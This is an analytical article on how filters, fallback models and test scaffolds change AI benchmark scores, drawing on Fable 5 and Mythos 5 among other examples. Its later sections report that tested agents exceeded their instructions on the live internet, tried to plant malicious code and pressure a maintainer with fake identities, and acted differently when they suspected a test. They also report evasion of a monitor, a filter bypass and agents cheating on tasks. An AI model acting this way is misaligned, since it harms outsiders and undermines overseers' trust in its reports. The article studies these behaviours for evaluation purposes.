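Settings unrelated to filters can also change a safety score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), the largest study of this kind, tested six models in their February 2026 API versions. A scaffold is software that organises a model's work, for instance by having it reason in steps or by splitting a task among several copies. Gringras sent the models questions from four safety benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored answers. Gringras registered the main analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards.

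Two of the scaffolds changed the pooled safety score by less than one percentage point. One had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and the other used several cooperating agents. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, processes each part separately and combines the answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, with a margin of error of less than one point.

Gringras traced much of this to a side effect of the splitting step. Many of the questions were multiple choice, and that step usually dropped the answer options, so the workers answered an open question. The final step then had to turn their replies back into a choice.

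In a follow-up experiment to isolate the effect of format, Gringras asked five models identical questions with and without answer options, collecting 4,400 answers. Removing the options raised the measured safety score by 4.8 points on the bias benchmark and by 19.6 points on the sycophancy benchmark. It lowered the score by 9.2 points on MMLU, a knowledge benchmark that served as a control.

When the format stayed the same and every worker saw the whole question, a scaffold made almost no difference. The models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 both with and without it on multiple choice, and 837 against 843 on open questions. Part of the format effect comes from the grading, because software read off the chosen option on multiple choice, while an AI model judged the free text on open questions. A change of 5 to 20 points therefore reflects the whole testing procedure and does not necessarily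 mean that the models behaved less safely.

A scaffold changes what the model reads and how it works, while a blocking filter only stops some of its output. A vendor's filter would also have nothing to flag on most of these questions, since few companies block answers for being too agreeable. Any filters on the vendors' APIs were presumably running in all four conditions, so the comparison doesn't measure their effect.

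In Gringras's results, the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. When each answer simply passes or fails, a factor can have an important effect and still explain a tiny share of the variation, so the 0.5% figure does not establish that filters and other components around the model matter little.

A system prompt cut Claude Opus 5's violation rate by 60%, from 3.66% to 1.46%. If both configurations received equal numbers of prompts, the system prompt would explain only about 0.5% of the variation in whether answers were harmful, because nearly all the answers were harmless either way. By the same calculation, Sharma and colleagues' classifiers would explain about two thirds of the variation on their attack prompts.

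Averaging across models can hide differences in a filter's effect, as it can with scaffolds. On the same sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. Averaging the two would make the scaffold appear to have almost no effect. A filter that only blocks can't make harmful answers more common, so opposite effects on the violation rate are unlikely. But it could still reduce violations a lot for one model and hardly at all for another.

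Gringras also reports a possible conflict, since Opus 4.6 helped build the testing software and was one of the models tested. The map-reduce result remained when Gringras excluded Opus, but the comparison between Opus and Llama can't be checked that way, so someone needs to repeat it with different software.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic switched off

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for tendencies such as deception, sycophancy and helping with misuse. Both companies relaxed some safeguards for the exercise. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes these safeguards as "some model-external safety filters attached to the API" that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) gives the same reason and adds that relaxing safeguards is common practice in tests of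 dangerous capabilities.

Neither company names the filters it turned off. Filters for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are an obvious guess, because some of Anthropic's test conversations involved those subjects. The description of the disabled filters as "some" also suggests that others stayed on. The models kept their refusal training, so the companies were testing something close to a raw endpoint, but they don't say exactly how close.

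Relaxing the filters made sense because Bowman and colleagues wanted to know how the models themselves behave. They found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests, while OpenAI's o3 was more resistant. They warn that safeguards they did not test may block many of these routes to misuse in practice. The results therefore do not show that ChatGPT helps with such requests.

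The exercise can't show how much the filters would have helped, because neither company published a second run with them on. It is also a weak basis for ranking the two vendors, because Bowman and colleagues ran OpenAI's models in software they had built for Claude, and some of those models made clear errors with the software's tools in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI says it was not aiming for exact comparisons.

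### Guard models tested on their own

Some vendors offer guard models, which are filters that a customer can place in front of any AI system. Testing them separately doesn't require access to a vendor's raw endpoint. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* reports a test of several such products on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. Some guards caught more of the harmful prompts than others but also blocked more of the harmless ones. The company concludes that no single guard is best. It ran the test in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own guards were among those tested, though it describes the analysis as independent.

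Artificial Analysis tested the guards on prompts alone, so it measured the share of harmful prompts each guard flags, not its catch rate, which counts harmful answers. A model would have refused many of those prompts anyway, and flagging them adds no safety. A guard that flags 90% of harmful prompts might stop far fewer than 90% of a model's harmful answers if the prompts it misses are the ones the model also fails to refuse.

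The mix of prompts matters as well. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, the largest of the three datasets, are harmful. In XSTest, a smaller set built to provoke false alarms, it is 200 out of 450. Imagine a guard that flags 80% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones in both:

| | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (5,083 prompts) | 285 | 236 | 45% |
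| XSTest (450 prompts) | 160 | about 12 | 7% |

The guard is equally accurate in both rows, but on ToxicChat nearly half of its alarms are false. Artificial Analysis's main score, F1, combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. This imaginary guard would score about 0.65 on ToxicChat and 0.86 on XSTest. Real traffic usually contains even less harmful material than ToxicChat, so a guard's false alarms tend to outnumber its correct ones unless it flags very few harmless prompts.

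An ordinary language model can also do a guard's job, and here the choice of model makes a striking difference. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Claude models refused to deal with the same set of biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless:

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
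| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |

Sonnet and Opus refused toxin sequences at similar rates, with a difference within the margin of error, but Opus refused less than a fifth as many harmless sequences, a difference far outside that margin. These are refusals to engage, not verdicts from a trained guard, and a model may refuse without having recognised what a sequence is. Still, the results show that one can infer little about a screener's error rates from the vendor's name or from knowing that it is "a Claude model".

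### Measured effects and inferred ones

Few of these comparisons changed the filter and nothing else.

| Comparison | What differed | Evidence on the size of a filter's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without classifiers | The classifiers | Direct, for ten questions on chemical weapons |
| Mistral model with and without a filter | The filter | Direct, but with unreliable grading |
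| Four designs of Anthropic's classifiers | The filter and usually the model | Indirect, with no unfiltered run |
| Web against API | Possibly filters, system prompts and settings | Indirect |
| OpenAI–Anthropic cross-evaluation | The models, with some filters relaxed | None |
| Scaffolds and answer formats | The way the model receives its task | None |
| Guard models alone | The guard | Indirect, since no model answered |

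The strongest direct result, the 95%, comes from the company that built the filter and was measured on the subject the filter was built for. It is probably near the upper end of what filters achieve, though that is no reason to doubt it. Filtering subtle requests on many subjects with a general-purpose filter is harder. The indirect results mostly also show fewer harmful answers and more over-refusal, but they don't narrow down the size of either change.

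There is no estimate of the average effect across models, because none of these studies put the same filter in front of several models and sent them the same prompts. Even with such an average, Gringras's results on Opus and Llama are a reason to be careful about applying it to any one product. A benchmark operator that has tested only the guarded endpoint therefore can't work out the raw score by adding a standard correction and has to test the raw endpoint as well.

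## Capability scores when a safeguard blocks or reroutes a question

A filter that improves a product's safety score can lower its capability score. Biology and computer security benchmarks contain many questions that a classifier will flag as dangerous, so some never reach the model the operator meant to test. The operator then has to decide how to score those questions, and the choice can change a product's rank by dozens of places.

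### Four ways to score a blocked question

Suppose an operator sends ten questions to a new model behind a filter. Seven get through, and the model answers six of them correctly. The filter flags the other three, which the model would also have answered correctly, so its raw score would be 9 out of 10. The vendor's older model, which has no filter, correctly answers five of the seven that got through and two of the three that were flagged, so it scores 7 out of 10.

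| Rule for the three flagged questions | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count each block as a wrong answer | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Send each question once more, and count a second block as wrong | 7 of 10, if one gets through | 70% |
| Let the older model answer (fallback) | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Drop the flagged questions | 6 of 7 | 86% |

Counting blocked questions as wrong answers makes the new product look worse than the old model. This is fair if the product returns nothing when its filter blocks a question, because a customer would get no answer either. But the resulting score is a poor measure of the model's skill.

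Retrying a blocked question only helps if the filter sometimes gives a different result for the same text. The score then depends on how many retries the operator allows, so that number has to be fixed in advance.

The fallback score measures the performance a customer gets with fallback switched on, but it combines answers from two models. Dropping the flagged questions isolates the new model but changes the test, so the older model should be scored on the same seven remaining questions, where it gets 71%. This comparison covers only subjects the filter doesn't flag, and a security benchmark may have hardly any questions left.

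None of the four rules recovers the raw score of 90%. All four also require the operator to know which questions were flagged, so the operator could not have applied them to the hidden limit in the first release of Fable 5.

### The fallback formula

If b is the share of items that the filter flags, the score with fallback is:

guarded score = (1 − b) × the strong model's score on items that pass + b × the fallback's score on flagged items

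In the example, the main model answers 70% of the questions and gets 6/7 of them right, while the fallback answers the other 30% and gets 2/3 right. The combined score is 0.7 × 6/7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.8, or 80%. If the fallback's score is set to zero, the result is 60%, the same as when blocked questions are counted as wrong.

The calculation needs the new model's score on the questions the filter let through and the other model's score on the questions it flagged. Using the two models' overall scores, 90% and 70%, would give 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 = 84%, which is too high because the filter flagged the questions on which the new model was strongest. This can easily happen in practice, since vendors aim their filters at the subjects where a new model is unusually capable.

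Subtracting the guarded score from the raw score gives the cost of the safeguard:

raw score − guarded score = b × (strong model's score on flagged items − fallback's score on flagged items)

The drop in score here is 0.3 × (100 − 67), or about 10 points. The drop is small if the filter rarely triggers or if the fallback is nearly as good on the questions it takes over. The formula treats each item as answered by one model, so it is only approximate for long tasks in which the fallback takes over partway.

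### Which version earned the published scores

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, which has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. According to the launch announcement, Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for suspected attempts to train a competing model on its answers. The announcement compared both versions with rival models in a single table.

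According to Digital Applied (2026), that table shows the higher of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scores. An asterisk marks the benchmarks, including those in cybersecurity and biology, where the score is from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performs closer to Opus 4.8. A reader who missed the asterisks would credit Fable 5, the public product, with capabilities that its filters block.

The system card is clearer, because Anthropic gives each version its own column. Of the 26 rows in its summary of capability results, 15 have a score only for Mythos 5, seven only for Fable 5 and four for both. One legal benchmark has a Mythos score for its public questions and a Fable score for its private ones. Only the four shared rows allow a direct comparison:

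| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 78.7% |

The choice of version hardly matters in three of the rows, but it matters more on Terminal-Bench, where Mythos 5 leads OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 4.6 points and Fable 5 leads it by only 0.9. Anthropic reports that 20.9% of Fable's trials triggered a safeguard, after which Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. If Anthropic had counted those trials as failures, Fable could have scored at most 79.1%, below both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

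The overall scores of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 are 5.3 points apart, so the formula predicts a loss of about 1.1 points from the fallback. The actual loss was 3.7 points, which implies a gap of nearly 18 points on the flagged trials. The filter may have flagged the tasks on which the stronger model had the biggest advantage, or changing models partway through may have lowered the score. Chance could also account for much of the difference, since each score is based on only about 445 trials.

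For cybersecurity, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with the safeguards off and published no separate scores for Fable 5. Fable's classifiers had fired so consistently on these tests that Anthropic considered its performance nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. The biology benchmark in the summary also has a score for Mythos but not for Fable. The Mythos scores show what someone misusing the model could gain if the filters failed, but for a customer who can only buy Fable, the Opus 4.8 column is the better guide in both subjects.

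The names "Mythos" and "Fable" are easy to mix up. Two days after publishing the system card, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on its charts for three benchmarks.

### Why "under 5% of sessions" doesn't carry over to a benchmark

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure describes ordinary use, whereas the share of benchmark questions that trigger them depends on the benchmark's content.

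Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested Fable 5 before its release, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a combination of ten benchmarks. Most of the fallbacks were on science questions. The rate was only 2% on GDPval-AA, one of the ten benchmarks, which consists of professional work tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collected results from several other testers.

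| Test or traffic | Share flagged | Counted in |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Under 5% | Sessions |
| GDPval-AA | 2% | Tasks |
| Intelligence Index | About 8% | Tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 9% | Tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.9% | Trials |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks) | About 35% | Tasks |
| ExploitBench (browser attacks) | 99.3% | Trials |

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 reached 78% of the possible milestones and Opus 4.8 reached 40%. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 trials, so the formula predicts a score of just over 40% for Fable 5. With the 5% figure, it would predict about 76%. Both predictions use the overall scores as a stand-in for the scores on each group of trials. They also ignore any progress the stronger model made before the handover,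 which happened after 27 turns on average.

When Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests on Fable 5 with flagged requests blocked and no fallback, the model made no progress. The same weights can therefore score 78%, about 40% or close to zero on attack tasks, depending on the endpoint and its settings.

A task's length, as well as its subject, affects how likely a filter is to interrupt it. If a filter had a 1% chance of firing on each turn, independently of the others, it would interrupt about 40% of 50-turn tasks. A large share of long tasks can therefore end up with the fallback model even when the rate per request is tiny.

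An operator cannot always predict which benchmarks a filter will affect. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled file and documentation. The task sounds like ordinary programming, but Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers cover that kind of work.

### How independent testers scored Fable 5

Independent testers had little time at first because Anthropic suspended access to both versions within a week of release and restored it later. They also couldn't get access to Mythos 5, so they couldn't measure the raw score for comparison.

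Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 with the fallback on and listed Opus 4.8 as the fallback model beside the results. This configuration came first on the Intelligence Index with 64.9. It scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, while Anthropic reports 59% for Mythos 5 without tools. The safeguards probably explain little of that gap. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 are about 9 points apart in Anthropic's own tests and 9% of the questions fell back, so the estimated loss from the formula is roughly one point. Anthropic's score for Opus 4.8 is also about 4 points higher than the one Artificial Analysis measured, which suggests that the two organizations ran the test differently.

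*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, published two sets of scores. One included Opus 4.8's answers, and the other counted every refusal as a failure.

| Vals AI result for Fable 5 | With fallback | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
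| Rank on GPQA Diamond | 2nd | 94th |

The overall index barely changed, but the product fell 92 places on GPQA. A vendor that could lose that many places has an obvious reason to loosen a filter before a test.

Publishing both scores also lets readers estimate how often the filter flagged a question. The 37.6-point difference on GPQA consists of flagged questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the filter must have flagged at least 37.6% of the questions. It can't have flagged more than 44.4%, because Fable itself answered 55.6% correctly. If Vals AI had dropped the flagged questions instead, Fable's score would have been somewhere between 89% and 100%. Readers can't work out these ranges from either score alone, which is one reason for operators to report the share of flagged questions.

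Agents' Last Exam separates the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone from the diverted tasks, in which Opus 4.8 took part. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. This comparison excludes the diverted tasks properly because it scores every model on the same remaining tasks. Fable's pass rate on the diverted tasks was 17.6%.

The combined pass rate of 22.0% doesn't quite fit these figures. The formula gives 21.0% if 35% of tasks were diverted, and it would give 22.0% only if about 15% were. The evaluators may have counted refusals and completed handovers differently. Separating the tasks took extra work because Anthropic's coding tool recorded each change of model in a separate log entry rather than in the answer.

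The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, didn't publish a verified score. It objected to Anthropic's rule of keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days, which would have exposed the test's private questions. It offered to run the test if it could do so without handing over the questions.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. This is a fair description of cybersecurity and much of biology, where testers had to rely on Anthropic's figures for Mythos, but it is too strong for subjects that don't trigger the filters, where they could measure the model directly.

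### The 5.1 and 5.2 versions

After Fable 5, Anthropic changed the filters as well as the weights. Since Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, the public version has allowed users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic also reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. A higher score than Fable 5's on a security benchmark could therefore come from a better model, a more permissive filter or both.

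On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the command-line test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to TechSpot. Vellum, which sells tools for building AI products, says Anthropic measured this gap with earlier, less precise filters and expected the released product's filters to narrow it. Vellum calls 55.8% the honest number for buyers. It is a better guide for them than the Mythos score, but it probably understates the released product's performance.

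Artificial Analysis again tested the new version with the fallback on, and reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. The earlier 8% was a share of tasks. If rerouted answers are shorter than average, they make up a smaller share of tokens than of tasks, so the two figures don't show whether rerouting became less common.

A little rerouting can decide a close ranking. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on the Intelligence Index and Fable 5 with fallback scored 60. If 8% of Fable's tasks still fell back, and the fallback model scored 13 points lower on them than Fable would have, that would be enough to explain the one-point difference. Opus 5 also falls back on some cybersecurity requests, but not on biology requests. The ranking of the two products is still valid, but it is weak evidence about which underlying model is stronger.

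In November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again with the same weights. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes two fallbacks for Fable 5.2, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. The formula then needs a separate term for each:

guarded score = (1 − b₁ − b₂) × strong model's score on items that pass + b₁ × Opus 4.8's score on flagged security items + b₂ × Opus 5's score on flagged biology items

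Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across its applications. Like the 5% figure, this reduction is a poor guide to results on a specialised benchmark. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing (trial attacks on a system), so a benchmark of such tasks could have a flagged share close to 100% under both versions.

The headline results for 5.2 also come from both configurations. Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* lists a coding score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2 and a security score of 89.6% for Mythos 5.2. The security score is the share of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities that the model found again. Opus 5.5 found 81.3% of them after Anthropic disabled its safeguards for the test, so comparing it with Mythos 5.2 is a sound comparison of two raw models. Fable 5.2 might come close to the Mythos score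 if its filter treats the test as permitted bug-finding, or it might fall well short.

The choice of test also matters. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote in which Anthropic says that, on its other evaluations, the new model's security skills are roughly on par with those of Opus 5.5.

### When the safeguard is in the weights

The Chinese company Moonshot took a different approach to limiting misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data.

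Testing through a different endpoint doesn't restore a skill that a model loses this way. Anthropic can switch off a filter to give a vetted security team the full model, but Moonshot has no filter to switch off, so defenders lose the same skill as attackers. Moonshot has since published the weights, so someone could train the missing knowledge back in, but the result would be a different model.

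The scoring rules make no difference here either. If the model fails a task because it was never given the missing material, the operator records an ordinary wrong answer and has nothing to drop, retry or reroute.

Raw endpoints are harder to compare because a raw score for Mythos 5 leaves out Anthropic's main safeguard against hacking, while a raw score for Kimi K3.1 Pro includes Moonshot's. A table of raw scores would show what each set of weights can do, but these safeguards would lower only Moonshot's score.

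## Which endpoint a benchmark should require

A benchmark operator that wants comparable results needs a rule about which version of a product each vendor submits. It can require the raw endpoint, the guarded endpoint or both, or accept either and put them in separate classes. The arguments for these rules rest on assumptions that hold only for some products and some kinds of harm.

### The argument for raw endpoints

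External safeguards can fail, and a raw test shows how the model behaves without them. In June 2026, days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a US government order forced Anthropic to switch off both versions for all its customers. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way past Fable 5's filters. According to Quartz, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on the models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on most forbidden requests. A method that works on only a few requests would be consistent with both accounts.

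Anthropic reviewed one demonstration, in which the bypass was used to find a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. This is the company's own account, and the government's letter gave no details. The episode is good evidence that a heavily tested filter can have gaps, but weak evidence about how much harm a gap allows.

Someone who prefers guarded tests can object that occasional filter failures hardly change a product's average. In the earlier invented example, vendor A's violation rate was 12% without its filter and 3% with it, and vendor B's guarded product had a rate of 4.8%. If A's filter is down for a share f of requests, A's average rate is 3% + f × 9%, which reaches 4.8% when f is 0.2. A's filter would therefore have to be down for more than a fifth of requests before B's product was safer.

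This objection holds for ordinary users, who run into failures by chance, but not for someone who has found a way past the filter and can use it on every request. The raw rates are a better guide to the risk from that person, and by those rates A's model is twice as bad as B's. The case for raw testing is therefore much stronger for weapons and hacking, where one determined person could do great damage, than for rude or biased answers.

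Another premise is that users of open-weight models may run no filter. iAfrica quotes Zico Kolter, a co-founder of the AI safety startup Gray Swan, who says that a company hosting such a model wants to know that it "has reasonable alignment built in" by default. A raw test measures that alignment directly. But the premise gives no reason to test closed products raw, since most of their customers can't remove the filter. And it applies only to hosts who leave the weights unchanged. Someone with bad intentions can also train away the refusals, so even the raw score makes the model look safer than it is in that person's hands.

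Refusal training complicates the remaining premise, that only a raw test isolates the model, because each vendor trains its model differently and the training stays in place at a raw endpoint. Refusal training belongs in a comparison of released models because it is part of what each vendor released, but a comparison of what models can do needs helpful-only versions.

"Raw" also needs a definition. Quartz describes Mythos 5 as Fable 5 with "some" of its constraints removed, while iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes it as shipping without Fable 5's safety classifiers. A benchmark operator that accepted a "raw" entry would have to ask the vendor which filters were off.

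### Getting and handling raw access

Few customers use the raw endpoint of a closed model. Vendors can also refuse to provide one, even to a government. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, helped test Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic left AISI out of the next round of testing.

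eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* explains what this cost. In the earlier round, testers had worked with early safeguards and data from the classifiers, and Anthropic had changed its defences in response. A review after release can still find problems, but it comes too late to change the safeguards before launch. AISI did later test Mythos 5.1. An ordinary benchmark operator has less to offer a vendor than AISI does, so a rule that admits only raw endpoints would probably leave some leading products out of the table.

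Raw access also creates risks, because someone could steal an outside tester's credentials and a capable model without filters can do damage during the test. In July 2026, for example, models that AISI was testing took unauthorised action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests and resumed most of its work about two months later, after restricting internet access, starting to monitor tests as they run and reviewing how the tests were designed.

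A benchmark that sends single questions to a chatbot needs far less protection than one that gives an agent tools and an internet connection. For the agent benchmark, an operator can have the vendor or a government tester run the prompts under its rules, so that it doesn't need to hold the raw endpoint itself. Readers then have to trust a vendor's figures about its own product or wait for a government tester that has the right access.

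### What AISI's test of Mythos 5 implies for Fable 5

The July test is the best-documented case of a raw result that people could easily misread as a finding about a public product. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute gave seven models a security challenge in a simulated network, for 122 runs in total. The institute left internet access on and switched off the vendors' cybersecurity classifiers to measure the most the models could do. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet.

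Mythos 5 took 17 of these 19 actions. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the behaviour occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. This 21% isn't a reliable rate even for the raw model. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, AISI had also set up the task wrongly, and the agent believed it couldn't succeed without going beyond its instructions. Mythos 5 sometimes crossed the line in correctly configured runs too, so the mistake explains only part of the behaviour.

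Anthropic responded that AISI had tested under "deliberately permissive conditions" (Gökmen, 2026, *AI models used fake identities to target real people during testing*). The test conditions matter a great deal for Fable 5 because it has the same weights as Mythos 5 but passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. A later AISI study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), allows a rough estimate of the difference. It tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges with the classifiers off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8%.

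If Fable 5's filters flagged these challenges as often as they flagged ExploitBench, in 99.3% of trials, the fallback formula would give 0.007 × 60% + 0.993 × 8%, or a little over 8%. The flagging rate comes from a different test, and the formula leaves out anything the stronger model does before the handover. The 8% used for Opus 4.8 could also be too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, or too high for the public product, because AISI switched off the classifiers for Opus as well. Still, the estimate suggests that the raw 60% greatly overstates how often Fable 5 would do this on a security task. With blocking instead of fallback, the rate would probably be close to zero.

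The filters are less reassuring outside cybersecurity. When an agent exceeds its instructions on an ordinary office task, a filter for dangerous subjects may have nothing to flag, and Fable 5 would then do the task with the same weights as Mythos 5. Monitoring may not help either. In a separate incident during Anthropic's testing, the company's offline monitor would probably have missed the model's behaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate. But Järviniemi and colleagues tested only security challenges, and they say they have no evidence on how far the behaviour extends to other work. AISI's result is a reason to test Fable 5 on such work, but it doesn't show how often the behaviour would occur there.

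Järviniemi and colleagues also found that asking a model about its conduct can be misleading. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it often answered that continuing would harm a real person, but it went ahead when it resumed the task. A benchmark of plain questions would not have revealed this problem at either a raw or a guarded endpoint.

AISI says the configurations it tested are not commercially available. That is true for Fable 5's customers but less clearly true for the security organisations that Anthropic invites to use Mythos 5. They also run the model without Fable 5's classifiers, though they may have protections that AISI's test lacked, such as monitoring or tighter network controls. Even so, AISI's setup was much closer to what these organisations use than to the public product, so they have reason to take the result almost at face value.

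The later study also suggests that a raw test may not fully isolate the model, because models may differ in how seriously they take the test. All eight models ran without classifiers, so they were compared at the same layer. Opus 5 delivered malicious code in 1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none, which looks like a large improvement on Mythos 5. But the newer Anthropic models more often voiced suspicion that they were in an alignment test, while Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would persist in real use. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of its runs, but this figure is hard to interpret because, across all its runs, including those without an attack, the model stated 89% of the time that its tools' results were fabricated.

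### The argument for guarded endpoints

Most users of a closed product reach it through its filters, so a guarded test describes their experience better than a raw one. The Singapore AI Safety Institute makes a related argument for what it calls "realistic access". It says that risks change form once a model becomes part of a product. A general model might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot built on it might invent a refund policy, and an agent might go on to pay the wrong refund. The institute therefore wants testers to reproduce even a product's memory of earlier conversations. It warns that a model with a strong leaderboard score may still fail once a company adds its own data and guardrails.

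The institute's advice is for people who test one finished application, so a public benchmark can follow it only partly. A benchmark operator can test the vendor's default API or chat application, but not every product that businesses have built on that API with their own instructions and filters. A guarded score reflects what those businesses' customers get better than a raw score does, but it can still be noticeably off.

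Guarded tests also give vendors credit for investing in filters, which raw tests do not measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a guarded test in which the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four products. The estimated cost of reliably defeating their safeguards varied more than a hundredfold, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the most resistant. FAR.AI attributes the best results to more than a year of steady work on layers of defence.

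FAR.AI's definition of safeguards includes refusal training, filters on requests and answers, and monitors that read a model's reasoning. Fable 5 is by definition the filtered version of its weights. The leaderboard therefore compares guarded endpoints, though FAR.AI didn't specify in its launch announcement whether it used the applications or the APIs, or which filters the other vendors had in place. A test of raw endpoints might have produced a very different ranking, since the external filters provided most of the protection against determined attackers in Anthropic's public contest, described earlier.

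However, strong filters can hide a dangerous model. FAR.AI's cost figures measure how hard it is to get past the safeguards, not how useful the answers are afterwards. A product that costs $14,000 to defeat and then gives expert help with a weapon could be more dangerous than one that costs $58 and gives textbook knowledge. FAR.AI partly answers this concern by noting that attackers who fail with one model will try another, so the weakest products matter a great deal. This is a good reason to publish guarded results, but it doesn't help readers judge what would happen if the best filter failed.

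Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in early December 2026, covers more kinds of risk. Its 17 benchmarks include tests of whether agents cheat on tasks, how easily outsiders can manipulate them and how politically biased they are. iAfrica reports that products differed greatly and that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones.

The tracker probably mixes guarded and raw endpoints, since it lists the guarded Fable 5.2 alongside open-weight models, which may have had no filter. The coverage names the models but not the access routes or settings, so it isn't possible to say more about individual rows. If the open-weight models ran without filters, missing safeguards may explain part of their weakness, rather than the models themselves.

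The choice of endpoint matters more for some of the 17 benchmarks than for others. A filter against weapons questions could greatly change a result on chemical and biological misuse. An agent that cheats on a coding task would rarely trigger such a filter, so the endpoint probably explains little of the range in Gray Swan's cheating rates, from 0.8% to 62.8%. An operator may therefore need a strict endpoint rule for some tests and little or no rule for others.

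### Filters that change and filters that hosts choose

A guarded result can also go out of date while the model stays the same. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic was "deliberately more conservative" with its filters, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and it expected to divert fewer harmless requests over time. It changed the hidden safeguard within days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes how Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on July 1 with additional safeguards, after the government lifted its order.

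At least three guarded versions of Fable 5 therefore existed in its first month. FAR.AI published its leaderboard on July 29, so its Fable 5 result most likely describes the July version. A benchmark run in the second week of June would have tested a different version under the same model name.

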